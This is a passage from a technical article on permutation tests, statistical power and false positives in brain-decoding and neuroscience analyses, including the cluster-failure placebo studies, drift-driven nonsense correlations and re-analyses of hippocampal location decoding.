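At the stricter 1% level, the test detects the 60% classifier about 14% of the time with 40 cases and 70% of the time with 200. To have an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level, a study needs about 37 cases if the true accuracy is 70%, about 150 if it is 60%, and about 620 if it is 55%. Halving the distance from chance roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

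Suppose a study of 40 people finds no significant effect. That would happen 95% of the time if the classifier had learned nothing, and 65% of the time if its true accuracy were 60%. The result therefore raises the odds that the classifier has learned nothing, rather than being 60% accurate, by a factor of only about 1.5. With 200 people, the two probabilities are 95% and 11%, and the factor is above 8.

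If 23 of 40 predictions are correct, the accuracy is 57.5%, and a simple 95% interval runs from about 42% to 73%. That range includes both chance performance and a fairly good classifier. Even with 100 cases, the interval extends about 10 points either way. Gaël Varoquaux and colleagues compared common decoders on several brain-imaging datasets in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2016) and found similar uncertainty, with typical confidence intervals of 10%.

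Ojala and Garriga's formula assumes that predictions are independent, so it somewhat overestimates the chance of detecting a real effect under cross-validation. With 120 cases and a classifier whose true accuracy is 60%, the formula puts that chance at 71%. If the classifier's scores vary as widely as those in the noise simulations by Nolan and colleagues, the chance is only about 52%. The permutation test rightly sets a higher threshold to account for this wider variation, so it misses more real effects.

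### Group means against accuracy

A permutation test works with any score, and accuracy may not be the best choice. An older alternative is to compare the averages of the two groups directly. Hotelling's T², from 1931, extends the t-test to many features at once:

T² ∝ (difference in averages)ᵀ × (covariance matrix)⁻¹ × (difference in averages)

The covariance matrix describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Using it gives more weight to differences that are large relative to the noise. With 23 features the matrix has 276 distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from 40 cases. Statisticians have therefore developed small-sample versions that simplify the matrix, for example by ignoring the correlations.

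Rosenblatt and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,000 simulated datasets for each effect size, each with 40 cases and 23 features. In the basic setting, the features were independent and normally distributed, and one class had a higher average on every feature, by a quarter or half of a standard deviation. The classifiers were linear discriminant analysis, which draws a flat boundary from the group averages and the covariance matrix, and linear support vector machines. The researchers tested every score, including those based on averages, with the same permutation test of 300 shuffles, so only the choice of score differed.

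All the tests kept their false-positive rates at or below 5%. The tests on averages detected the difference more often than the tests on accuracy, and the gap was clearest for the weaker effect. This advantage shrank but persisted when the noise had heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a bell curve produces. When the features were correlated and the classes differed along a direction in which the data varied little, neither kind of test was clearly better. Performance there depended instead on regularisation, which simplifies a model or a covariance estimate to make it more stable. The unregularised tests did better because regularisation hid the signal.

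They also tried both approaches on real brain scans of about 200 people listening to 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. Using Stelzer's method for combining participants, the test on averages found 1,232 regions that distinguished the two kinds of sound. The test on a support vector machine's accuracy found 441, of which 399 were also found by the test on averages. Nobody knows how many regions truly differ, so this comparison doesn't directly measure power. But both analyses limited the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, so most of the 833 extra regions are probably real, at least in the sense that some participants' scans distinguish the two kinds of sound.

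### Where the accuracy score loses power

Rosenblatt and colleagues say that tests on accuracy miss effects largely because accuracy can take only a few values. With 40 cases, coin-toss guessing gets at least 26 right 4.0% of the time and at least 25 right 7.7% of the time. A test at the 5% level must therefore require 26 correct answers, which makes its false-positive rate 4%. For a classifier that is 60% accurate, this lowers the chance of detection from 35% to about 32%.

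That loss is too small to explain the whole gap. When Rosenblatt and colleagues broke ties at random, which makes the test use its full 5% significance level, power improved only slightly. They later repeated the comparison with 400 cases and 230 features, where accuracy moves in steps of a quarter of a percentage point, and got qualitatively similar results.

A more important loss of power probably comes from counting each prediction only as right or wrong. A scan just on the correct side of the boundary then counts as much as one far from it, and a narrow miss as much as a bad error. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) supports this explanation. A score built from the numerical output of linear discriminant analysis has the same power as Hotelling's test in large samples. In the paper's simulations, the accuracy of the same method had less power, on both held-out and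 training cases. So a test based on a classifier need not lose power if its score uses the size of the classifier's output. Aliferis and colleagues replaced accuracy with a finer-grained score in the cancer re-analysis, though they changed other things as well.

Holding data back for testing also makes real effects harder to detect. In Rosenblatt's weaker setting, each feature alone would allow 55% accuracy, and a classifier given the true averages could combine all 23 features to reach 73%. A classifier that had to estimate the averages from 20 training cases would reach only about 62%, even if it were given the exact noise distribution. Testing it on the other 20 cases would detect the difference between the classes about 26% of the time. A test on averages that was also given the noise distribution, but used all 40 cases, would detect the difference about 55% of the time.

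Cross-validation recovers part of this loss because it tests every case. With four folds, the classifier trains on 30 cases and reaches about 63% accuracy. With 40 test cases, that gives roughly a 50% chance of detection, before any reduction from the overlap between training sets. Rosenblatt and colleagues improved detection further with the leave-one-out bootstrap, which trains on many samples drawn with replacement and tests each case only with classifiers not trained on it. Averaging over many samples lets the score vary in smaller steps, but the method still had less power than the tests on averages.

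### From 6.3 times the data to 1.77

In the 2017 version of their paper, Rosenblatt and colleagues wrote that an accuracy test needs at least 6.3 times as many cases as Hotelling's test to reach the same power. They derived the figure from the 2016 draft by Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman. The final version of that work, published in 2021 with Ilmun Kim as first author, gives a much lower minimum of √π, or about 1.77 times as many cases.

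They assume that the two classes follow bell curves with the same covariance matrix, and that the researcher knows this matrix. The classes are equally large, and half the data is for training. The number of features grows in proportion to the number of cases n, while the difference between the averages is weak. Write d for the number of features, Δ for the distance between the averages in units of the noise, and z for 1.645 at the 5% level. In large samples the two powers are then

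- Hotelling's test: Φ(−z + nΔ²/√(32d))
- accuracy of linear discriminant analysis: Φ(−z + nΔ²/√(32πd))

The only difference is the π, so the accuracy test needs √π times as many cases to match the test on averages. By this measure, 40 scans in an accuracy test are equivalent to about 23 in a test on averages.

The formulas suggest two reasons the earlier figure was so much higher. First, the draft treated the measured error as an average over half the actual number of test cases, which made the accuracy test look too noisy and gave a ratio of √(2π), or 2.5, between the two terms containing n. Second, Rosenblatt and colleagues appear to have squared that ratio, since 2.5 squared is 6.3. Squaring is the usual rule when the term grows with the square root of n, but here the term grows in proportion to n, so the ratio should be left unsquared. The introduction to the published paper no longer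 includes the 6.3, so anyone citing the 2017 version for this number should use 1.77 instead.

The factor of 1.77 is specific to these conditions. With equal classes, a single split that trains on 80% of the data raises it to about 2.2, and one that trains on 90% raises it to about 3. Heavier tails lower it, towards about 1.3 in the most extreme case the proof allows, because extreme values disturb averages more than they disturb counts of right and wrong answers. Ramdas and colleagues checked the formulas in simulations with 200 cases per class and 200 features, and the simulated power closely matched the prediction for weak effects. Their theory covers only a single split, so it doesn't establish how much repeated cross-validation would reduce the factor.

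This is a loss of efficiency, which enough data overcomes. Ramdas and colleagues also prove that the permutation test's power approaches 100% as the sample grows, provided the classifier's true accuracy stays above chance by some fixed margin. At the 5% level, 20 shuffles are enough for this result, however large the sample.

### When accuracy is the better score

Rosenblatt and colleagues accept that nothing can replace accuracy when the question is about the classifier itself. A hospital considering a diagnostic tool, or an engineer building a device that a paralysed person controls through brain signals, needs to know that a particular classifier can extract the information. A significant difference in averages doesn't establish that. In the setting that Ramdas and colleagues analyse, the best possible accuracy approaches 50% as the sample grows, while a test of the averages can still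 detect the difference. For uses that depend on the classifier, Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend larger samples, regularised classifiers and the leave-one-out bootstrap.

Classifiers can also find differences that tests on averages miss. In the earlier example, a brain measurement has the same average in both groups but three times the standard deviation in patients. A test on averages would reject only about 5% of the time, as if there were no effect. A classifier that learned to call extreme values ill would be right 74% of the time, and the formula gives it a 94% chance of detecting the difference with 40 cases. The problem is worse for text, images, curves and graphs. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) argues in its introduction that classical tests on averages or variances are inadequate for such data, and that a classifier can work wherever it estimates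 class probabilities consistently.

Rosenblatt and colleagues reply that a test on averages can be just as flexible. If a classifier transforms the features, for instance by adding their squares, a researcher can compare the averages of the transformed features. There are also tests for any difference between two distributions, and their 2021 simulations include two of these, which outperformed the accuracy tests in the basic setting. This is right in principle, but the researcher has to know which transformation to use, and learning a useful one from the data is the main reason to use a neural network.

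Other comparisons have favored classifiers. According to Rosenblatt and colleagues, one found a tree-based classifier preferable when only a few features differed, and another found neural networks preferable. They object that the neural-network examples had few features and large samples, so the network had enough data to learn from. This objection is fair for a study of 40 brain scans but much less so for one of 100,000 photographs.

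Ramdas and colleagues similarly recommend a test designed for a specific difference when data are scarce or have little structure and the researcher can say what kind of difference to expect. They recommend a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and highly structured, such as images of two species of beetle, and the difference is hard to specify. They base this advice on intuition and experiments, and acknowledge that a full theoretical justification would be very hard. Their advice implies using the test on averages for most small brain-imaging studies, provided that the researcher expects the effect to appear in the averages.

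### Lower accuracy, higher power

When researchers use accuracy, the way of splitting the data that gives the highest accuracy need not give the most power. *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* compared cross-validation schemes in simulations and on recordings from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. The most powerful scheme was repeated split-half, which trains on one half of the data, tests on the other, swaps them, and averages over many such splits. Its accuracy was slightly lower than that of the other schemes.

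Repeated split-half cross-validation gives lower accuracy than leave-one-out because each classifier learns from only half of the data. It has more power because its shuffled scores also vary less. The false-positive rates that Noirhomme and colleagues found for the binomial test allow a rough estimate of the accuracy needed for significance at the 5% level. With 100 cases, it is near 60% for leave-one-out and at or below 56% for two folds repeated ten times. A repeated split-half accuracy of 57% would then be significant, while a leave-one-out accuracy of 59% would not.

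Choosing a cross-validation scheme by its accuracy can therefore lead researchers to a less powerful test. Scrivener et al. (2023) describe a study in which two-fold cross-validation gave lower accuracies than schemes with more folds, but add that it may have more power. Simulated data or earlier recordings are a safer basis for the choice than the real labels, because researchers who try several schemes on the real labels would have to repeat that search in every shuffled run.

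*Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* recommends many short scanner runs over a few long ones. If researchers keep each run whole, they can divide four runs into halves in only three ways, but ten runs in 126 ways.

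## Real recordings paired with labels that cannot matter

Simulated noise has only the properties that its author gives it. If a program draws independent cases from a normal distribution, a test that assumes independent, normally distributed cases will pass the simulation, even if real recordings violate those assumptions. A placebo experiment avoids this problem by using real recordings, with their drift, correlation and artefacts. The researcher attaches labels that cannot be related to the recordings and runs the usual analysis many times. Every significant result is a false positive, as it would be in a simulation of pure noise.

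### Resting brains and imaginary tasks

The best-known example concerns average brain activation, not classifiers. In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson used scans of 396 healthy people in Beijing and Cambridge who had rested in the scanner without doing any task. They made up task schedules, such as 10 seconds of activity alternating with 10 seconds of rest, and used standard software to look for brain areas whose activity followed these schedules. One-sample tests checked whether the average activity of 20 or 40 people changed during the "task". Two-sample tests split the 20 or 40 people at random into two groups and checked whether the groups differed. Across all settings, the researchers ran almost two million analyses and counted how many found at least one significant area, which should happen in 5% of analyses.

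Testing each point of the brain separately gave false-positive rates at or below 5%. A more sensitive method could give much higher rates. It marks every point that passes a preliminary threshold, then tests whether any connected cluster of marked points is too large to be due to chance. With a preliminary threshold of p = 0.01, its false-positive rate reached 60%. The stricter threshold of p = 0.001 gave much lower rates. A popular rule of thumb, which combined the stricter threshold with a minimum cluster size of ten points, produced false positives in 50–90% of analyses with all but one of the software tools.

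The formulas in the software assume that the similarity between neighbouring points falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve, and that scans are equally smooth throughout the brain. In the real scans, similarity had a much longer tail and smoothness varied, so large clusters appeared by chance more often than the formulas allowed. Simulated noise smoothed with a bell-shaped filter would have met both assumptions, so testing the formulas on it would have made them look more accurate than they are on real scans.

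Permutation tests need neither assumption, and in the two-sample analyses they kept the false-positive rate to 5%. This is weaker evidence for them than it looks, because the researchers had assigned people to groups at random. Random assignment makes the labels exchangeable, so the counting proof already guaranteed the result. The one-sample analyses had no such guarantee, and there the permutation test sometimes failed.

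The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), added a third site, Oulu in Finland, and many people took it to discredit brain imaging as a whole. Eklund and colleagues filed a correction because two sentences were easy to read as overstating the results, according to the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). Flandin and Friston objected in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017) that the formulas fail only with a low preliminary threshold, which was already known. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 published fMRI studies had used the worst setting.

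### Flipping signs

A one-sample test has no second group to exchange labels with, so its permutation version flips signs. Each participant contributes one number, such as the difference in activity between task and rest. The researcher randomly reverses the signs of these numbers, recomputes the average across participants, and repeats this many times. With 12 participants there are 4,096 combinations of signs. The flips form a mathematical group, so the counting proof applies, but only if the errors are symmetric around zero, meaning that a participant's number is as likely to be +3 as −3 when there is no effect.

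The test is unreliable when errors are skewed. Suppose each participant has a 5 in 6 chance of scoring +2 and a 1 in 6 chance of scoring −10, so the expected score is zero. In 11% of studies with 12 participants, nobody scores −10. All 12 scores are then positive, and any change of sign would lower the average, so p is 1/4,096. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore gives a false positive 11% of the time. If the skew is reversed, the false-positive rate is below 1%.

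Maris (2020), in *Enlarging the Scope of Randomization and Permutation Tests in Neuroimaging and Neuroscience*, notes that the sign-flipping rates in the 2016 results ran from 0.8% to 40%, depending on the dataset and the score. Eklund and colleagues first blamed skew. In the follow-up they tried a transformation that reduces skew, a method that limits the influence of outliers, more corrections for head movement, and several other fixes. Some fixes brought the rate to 5% in some settings, but none worked in all of them.

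Maps showed that many of the false positives clustered around the large veins, especially the one that runs along the top of the brain. These errors arose because the imaginary tasks happened to correlate with fluctuations in the same place in many people, so the average there was not zero. A two-sample test isn't affected, because an artefact that both groups share cancels out.

The researchers finally corrected the rates with a program called ICA FIX, which splits each recording into components and removes the ones that a trained classifier identifies as noise. The rate for the Beijing data was close to 5% even without it. The Cambridge data needed both the cleaning and a two-sided test. For Oulu, where each measured point covered twice the volume of a Beijing one, they also had to retrain the program on hand-labelled components from ten Oulu participants. They found this combination by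 trying fixes on the same three datasets until the rates were right, and they checked it at only one level of smoothing, so another site might need something else.

Cleaning didn't fix the formula-based test, and making it two-sided raised its false-positive rate. A two-sided 5% test consists of two one-sided tests at 2.5%, and the formulas are less accurate at stricter levels. Tightening a one-sided test from 5% to 2.5% should halve its false positives, but it removed only 12% of them.

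Critics of the original study had objected that everyone had the same imaginary schedule, so resting people might have done something in step with it. The follow-up gave each person a different random schedule with two imaginary tasks, and the false-positive rates were, if anything, worse. All the one-sample figures come from 1,000 analyses of the same people, which are not 1,000 independent experiments. Even with no artefacts, the average of the 103 people from Oulu at a given point will typically be a tenth of a standard deviation away from zero, and groups of 40 drawn from them inherit that offset. By a rough calculation, a sound one-sided 5% test at that point would then reject in about 10% of the analyses if the offset is positive and 0.2% if it is negative.

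### Why accuracies are a harder case

Maris proposes an alternative to sign-flipping that doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. The researcher prepares two orders of the conditions, such as AABBABAB and its mirror image BBAABABA, and assigns each participant to one of them at random. The test keeps the recordings fixed, redoes the random assignment many times, and recomputes the group result. Maris proves that this controls the false-positive rate if the recordings are independent of the assigned order. (A companion paper with Geerligs deals with making such tests more sensitive.)

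For a simple difference between A and B, the arithmetic is the same as in sign-flipping, because giving a participant the mirror-image order turns A − B into B − A. But the justification is the random assignment of orders, which makes each difference as likely as its negative, however the veins affect the signal. The random assignment has to be planned before scanning starts, and it can't repair a study in which everyone had the same order.

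Many decoding studies flip the sign of each participant's accuracy minus chance, but Maris's justification doesn't apply to them. Swapping the class names leaves most classifiers' accuracy unchanged, so a participant with 58% accuracy would still have 58% under the mirror-image order, whereas sign-flipping would make it 42%. The test therefore assumes that cross-validated accuracies are symmetric around 50% when there is nothing to learn. The leave-one-out example, where a useless rule always scored 0%, shows that they may not even be centred on 50%.

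Shared nuisances are the greater danger, as in the vein example. If all 12 participants do the tasks in the same order and their recordings drift over time, the drift can lift every accuracy above 50%, and sign-flipping then gives p = 1/4,096. The test uses only the 12 accuracies, so it cannot account for the drift. A safer design randomly assigns each participant one of many possible task orders. Redrawing the orders by the same rule and retraining the classifiers each time then gives the null distribution.

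### Drifting signals

Drift also produces misleading correlations within a single recording. The statistician Udny Yule described such "nonsense correlations" in 1926. His example was an apparent link between mortality rates and the share of marriages that the Church of England conducted. Both had changed slowly over the years, and any two slow trends are likely to be correlated, positively or negatively.

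The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives a laboratory example. A mouse sees stimuli mostly on the left for about 100 trials, then mostly on the right, and the sides keep alternating. If the electrode slips after the first 100 trials and loses a neuron, that neuron will seem to fire only during "left" trials.

Shuffling single time points doesn't account for this, because it destroys the slow changes that produced the correlation. Suppose that two unrelated signals each have a correlation of 0.95 between one trial and the next, and a session has 200 trials. For long series, the variance of the correlation between two such signals is approximately

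(1/n) × (1 + ab) / (1 − ab)

where n is the number of trials, and a and b are the trial-to-trial correlations of the two signals. This gives a standard deviation of about 0.31. Shuffled trials are nearly independent, so their correlations have a standard deviation of only 0.07. A 5% test against the shuffled values would reject about two-thirds of the time. Recording ten times as many trials shrinks both figures by the same factor and leaves the false-positive rate where it was.

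### Neurons that follow the wrong experiment

Neuroscientists have reported that 12–40% of neurons in the striatum, deep in the brain, track "action values", an animal's running estimates of the reward each possible action will bring. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) ran a placebo test of this finding by simulating a learner that chose between two actions and comparing its action values with recordings from unrelated animals. The standard analysis should classify about 10% of unrelated neurons as action-value neurons, but it classified 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, and 43% of neurons from rats' basal ganglia, which include the striatum.

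Some earlier studies had noticed the problem. One tried to solve it by shuffling each neuron's activity within blocks of trials, but this restricted permutation test still classified unrelated neurons as action-value neurons. Doubling the number of blocks didn't help.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then compared each neuron with the action values from its own session and from other sessions, and counted it only if the relationship with its own session was unusually strong by comparison. In recordings from an earlier rat study, the share of action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%, when about 2% would be expected by chance. The stricter test misses some real effects, finding 29% of simulated neurons that truly followed action values, while the standard analysis found 42%. A loss of that size can't explain a fall from 32% to 3.6%, although the simulations used a more lenient threshold than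 the recordings. The later paper *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* accepts that slow fluctuations make such claims hard to establish, but argues that the signals are real.

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, made the same point with labels that nobody could defend. Meijer took public recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice and correlated each neuron's firing rate with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum during the recording. The shares of neurons with a significant correlation at the 5% level were:

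| Method | Significant neurons |
|---|---|
| Standard test, random numbers instead of prices | 4.9% |
| Standard test, Bitcoin | 70.5% |
| Standard test, Bitcoin, corrected for the number of neurons | 34.7% |
| Shuffled time points | 41.5% |
| Prices from other dates | 5.6% |
| Prices shifted within the session | 4.2% |

Correcting for the number of neurons doesn't help much because the individual p-values are already wrong. Removing the slow trends from the prices greatly reduced the number of significant neurons, which confirms that the correlations came from those trends.

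Shuffling time points may have helped even less than the table suggests. From Meijer's description, the p-value seems to count correlations in only one direction. If so, ignoring the other direction would by itself lower the 70.5% to about 37%, even if shuffling corrected nothing. The 5.6% for prices from other dates is less precise than a sample of 40,010 neurons would imply, because all neurons in a session share one price curve.

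### Cross-validation doesn't remove drift

Decoders have the same problem as correlations. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten slowly drifting neurons over 200 trials and used them to predict an unrelated variable, either a label that switched every 50–70 trials or a continuous signal that drifted like the neurons. When the held-out trials were chosen at random, the predictions beat a constant guess in 100% of simulations. Holding out runs of consecutive trials lowered this to 54% for the labels and 92% for the continuous signal. Training only on earlier trials lowered it further, to 1% and 61%.

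These figures count every prediction that did better than a constant guess, however slightly, so they are not comparable with a 5% significance level. They show that when both signals drift, an above-chance score on held-out data is not evidence of a relationship. The same problem affects EEG decoders trained on long blocks.

### Repairs and what they assume

The remedies all replace shuffled time points with something that keeps the drift intact, but they require different assumptions about the data.

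One option is to shift one signal in time. The simplest version, the circular shift, moves the end of the recording to the beginning. This usually creates a sudden jump where the two ends meet. The real recording has no such jump, so the shifted versions predict worse, which makes the real result look significant. In Harris's simulations, circular shifts gave far more false positives than linear shifts, which avoid the jump by using only the middle part of one signal and sliding a window over the other.

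*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020), also by Harris, gives the exact rule. With N shifts in each direction, the test rejects independence if the unshifted score ranks in the top α(N + 1) of all 2N + 1 scores. For α = 5% and N = 19, the unshifted score has to be the best of 39. Requiring only a place in the top 5% of all the scores is nearly twice as lenient and is valid only when N is very large. In simulations, the strict rule found a relationship between unrelated signals just under 3% of the time. It detected 89% of the real relationships with a continuous signal, against 91% for the lenient rule.

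The strict rule requires one of the two signals to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't depend on the time since the session began. A stationary signal can wander slowly, but it can't have a trend that recurs across sessions, such as every animal tiring towards the end, and a single session can't show which of the two it contains. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) proves a guarantee for p-values from time-shifted data when both signals are stationary, however strong the dependence within each. *Tests of independence for pairs of paths of non-stationary Gaussian processes* (2025) addresses the harder non-stationary case for signals that are Gaussian processes.

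Another option is to borrow labels from other sessions, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein did. Harris's version pairs each session's recording with the behaviour from a randomly chosen session and compares the total score with that of the true pairing. This allows any amount of drift, including fatigue, but it treats the sessions as exchangeable. If an animal's performance and the quality of its recordings both decline from day to day, the true pairing will score best even if the two are unrelated. Harris recommends at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings. Four sessions allow only 24, so the smallest possible p is 0.042, and a single tie with the true pairing would raise it above 0.05.

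Of the options, randomising the experiment requires the weakest assumptions. If a computer chose the timing of the blocks by a known random rule, the researcher can use the same rule to generate thousands of schedules that might have occurred, which Harris calls "pseudosessions". The researcher then retrains the decoder on each and compares the scores with the one from the real schedule. The recordings can drift in any way, because the proof relies only on the randomness of the schedule, as in Fisher's tea-tasting experiment. In the simulations, the p-values for unrelated signals were evenly spread, as they should be. The method can't be used for things the experimenter doesn't control, such as running speed or the animal's choices.

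Mixing the conditions from trial to trial also helps, but only if the analysis uses the randomised variable itself. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an experiment in which four reward settings were randomly mixed across trials. The learner's estimates of the rewards still changed slowly, so testing neurons against those estimates gave too many false positives. Testing them against the reward probabilities the experimenter set correctly identified 59% of the true action-value neurons and misclassified 8.5% of the randomly drifting neurons, about the rate expected by chance.

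## Brain-decoding findings that were re-analysed

Placebo experiments measure how often an analysis produces false positives, but checking whether a particular published finding is one requires repeating the analysis or the experiment. Researchers have done this for several claims about what a classifier can decode from human brain recordings. In the cases below, the main errors came from a calculation done after the shuffle or from a confound that shuffling the labels could not have exposed.

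### Reading location from the hippocampus

Rats and other animals have place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Recordings suggest that the cells for nearby spots are scattered at random. One measured point in a brain scan covers roughly 10,000 neurons, so if human brains work the same way, a scan of the hippocampus should look the same wherever the person is.

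*Decoding Neuronal Ensembles in the Human Hippocampus* (Hassabis, Chu and colleagues, 2009) reported that patterns of hippocampal activity differed between positions in a virtual room. Four men moved through two virtual rooms and stopped at four marked positions in each. At every stop the view tilted down to a floor that looked the same everywhere, and the classifier used only scans from that phase. The analysis trained a new classifier at each step of a searchlight, a small ball of neighbouring voxels that moves through the brain region.

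Hassabis and colleagues judged significance by shuffling the training labels 100 times, pooling the accuracies from all the searchlights, and taking the 95th percentile as a threshold. The threshold for telling two positions apart was 66%, or 37 correct scans out of 56. About 5% of searchlights pass such a threshold by chance, or around 200 in a hippocampus with 4,000. The researchers therefore compared the hippocampus with the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus. If every pass were due to chance, about the same proportion of searchlights should pass in both regions. In the position analyses, the proportion was significantly larger in the hippocampus in all four men.

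Nolan and colleagues objected to the design as well as the statistics. Each room had objects along its walls as orientation cues, and blood flow responds slowly, so a scan of someone looking at the floor may still reflect what they saw just before. Hassabis and colleagues had anticipated this and argued that people approached each position by varying paths. Varied paths weaken the link between a position and the last wall seen, but may not remove it.

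In the new experiment, 18 people moved around a circular virtual arena with two unmarked targets 10 metres apart. Each trial began with a one-second view of one of four landmarks. The landmarks then vanished, and the computer moved the person along one of 24 curved paths of equal length to one of the targets. There the person pressed a button to answer yes or no to "Yellow?" or "Blue?", the names of the two targets. The computer picked the question at random, so the button press did not reveal the location. Participants answered 96% of the questions correctly, which showed that they knew where they were.

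Nolan and colleagues tested whether a classifier could distinguish the two targets in 24 analyses, covering every combination of two drift-removal methods, smoothed and unsmoothed scans, the left and right hippocampus, and one, two or three scans per trial. They then repeated all 24 with a nonlinear classifier. None of the analyses found a significant location signal, and the typical p-value was above 0.3 even without correction for multiple testing. The same pipeline clearly distinguished moving through the arena from resting.

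Moving and resting are very different, though, so that check doesn't prove the method would catch a subtle signal. The group test also relied on the lowest accuracy in the sample. Going by the spread of scores in Nolan's noise simulation, that test would detect a true accuracy of 55% in all 18 people only about 57% of the time, compared with about 97% for a test on the average. The pooled scores of all 18 people are better evidence. Their distribution with the true labels matched the distribution with shuffled labels, and a five-point effect would have visibly shifted the true-label scores.

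Nolan and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts a score than another does. They first assumed that, if a signal exists, every true accuracy between 50% and 100% is equally likely. On that assumption, 15 of the 18 participants gave at least moderate evidence of no signal. When they treated weak signals as more likely than strong ones, only eight or nine did, and the rest were inconclusive. The data are therefore better evidence against a strong location signal than against a weak one.

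### The comparison after the shuffle

Nolan and colleagues then applied the 2009 method to their own scans. About half of the comparisons between regions were significant at the 5% level, although the other analyses had found nothing. They also compared each region with itself, using two random divisions of the same data into folds. About half of those comparisons were significant too, though a valid test should almost never find that a region differs from itself.

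The threshold from the shuffled labels was not the cause. Hassabis and colleagues had shuffled only the training labels, which Hebart's slides call invalid under cross-validation, but Nolan and colleagues shuffled all the labels and still got these results. The fault lies in the comparison between regions, which uses the standard error

√( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of searchlights in the two regions, and p is the proportion of all these searchlights that passed. The formula is for independent outcomes, but adjacent searchlights share most of their points, so when one passes by chance, its neighbours often pass too. In Nolan's scans, the accuracies of neighbouring searchlights were correlated at 0.72 to 0.74. As a result, one region can easily have twice the pass rate of another by chance.

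To test whether the overlap alone could cause the problem, Nolan and colleagues repeated the analysis on random noise in which every point was independent. Between 55% and 63% of the comparisons were significant. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, this rate means the true standard error is about 3.7 times the one from the formula.

The effect is visible in the original numbers, which Nolan and colleagues took from Hassabis's doctoral thesis. In one participant, 118 of 4,032 hippocampal searchlights (2.9%) passed the threshold, against 70 of 3,822 (1.8%) in the parahippocampal gyrus. By the formula, the difference is 3.2 standard errors from zero, which gives the reported p-value of 0.002. If the standard error were 3.7 times as large, p would be about 0.4. Both shares are below the 5% expected by chance, so neither region shows any sign of information about location. Of the 32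 shares in the thesis, 22 were below 5%.

Nolan and colleagues fixed the test by computing the difference between regions in each of 100 shuffled runs and using the spread of those differences as the standard error. The share of significant comparisons fell below 5%. Counting the significant searchlights is part of the pipeline, like feature selection, so the shuffled runs have to repeat it.

The new analysis removes the statistical support for the 2009 finding, though it used new scans rather than those of the original four men. Electrodes in epilepsy patients have recorded human place cells, so the only question is whether a scanner can detect them. Nolan and colleagues describe three other studies that reported a location signal, and find possible visual cues in all of them. One of the three also counted two phases of the same trial as independent trials, and another used the same images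 for training and testing. A pilot study of three people decoded location from the visual cortex but not from the hippocampus, which fits the suspicion that the signal came from visual cues.

In its 2012 user's guide, *Decoding information in the human hippocampus*, the original group described the 2009 study as a test of feasibility. The guide came out before the criticism and so doesn't address it.

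### The luck of the folds

Nolan and colleagues also measured how much a score depends on the random division into folds. They kept each participant's true labels and repeated the ten-fold cross-validation 1,000 times with different divisions, which gave the 24% share of the variance mentioned earlier. Shuffled scores had a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and 24% of that variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, so the same person's data can easily give 52% with one division and 55% with another.

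They estimated how many false positives a test gives if it ignores this variation. If the true variance of the scores is 24% larger than the researcher assumes, the cutoff for a two-sided test at the 5% level, 1.96 assumed standard deviations, is only 1.96/√1.24, or 1.76, true standard deviations. The two tails of a bell curve beyond that point together hold about 7.8% of its area, so the false-positive rate is about 7.8% instead of 5%. At the 1% level, it is 2.1%.

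An ordinary permutation test avoids this error because it draws a new random division for every shuffle. But the p-value of a real effect still depends on one random division. In some of Nolan's analyses comparing moving with resting, where the effect is real, different divisions gave p-values on both sides of 0.05. Two teams could analyse the same scans with the same code and disagree about significance because their random seeds differed. Averaging over many divisions, in the real run and in every shuffled run, largely removes this disagreement.

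### Confounds that differ from person to person

The error in the hippocampus case was arithmetical. *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* (Todd, Nystrom and Cohen, 2013) describes a problem that remains even when the arithmetic is right. Common decoding methods leave in confounds that the traditional analysis of average activation removes.

Suppose 12 people each follow two rules in the scanner, and a researcher wants to know whether a brain area represents the rule. Six people find rule A harder and respond more slowly under it, and the other six find rule B harder. The area does not represent the rule, but it is more active when a person takes longer to respond, and each person's harder rule raises its activity by one standard deviation. The average difference between A and B across the group is zero because the six positive differences cancel the six negative ones, so the traditional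 analysis correctly finds no effect.

Accuracy doesn't depend on the direction of an effect, whether the effect is real or comes from a confound. A classifier trained separately for each person is right about 69% of the time for everyone, so the group average is also about 69%.

Shuffling each person's labels breaks their link to this confound as well as to any real effect, as it does with a scanner difference, so p is tiny. The scans do contain information that predicts the rule, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the area represents rules. According to the magazine Discover, Todd and colleagues object only to this kind of conclusion, not to the claim that a region can predict behaviour.

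A permutation test protects against differences that arise by chance. If a person happens to be slower on this session's A trials, without any lasting tendency to be, shuffled labels will produce similar differences about as often. The test doesn't protect against differences that are real for that person, and counterbalancing across participants deliberately creates such differences. If half the participants see a red cue for rule A and the other half see a blue one, the colour cancels out in the group average, but it identifies the rule perfectly within each person.

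Restricted permutation partly solves this problem. The researcher can shuffle labels only among trials with similar response times, so that every shuffle preserves the excess of one rule among slow trials. Small differences remain within each band of response times, and if one rule is always slower than the other, there are no similar trials with different labels to swap.

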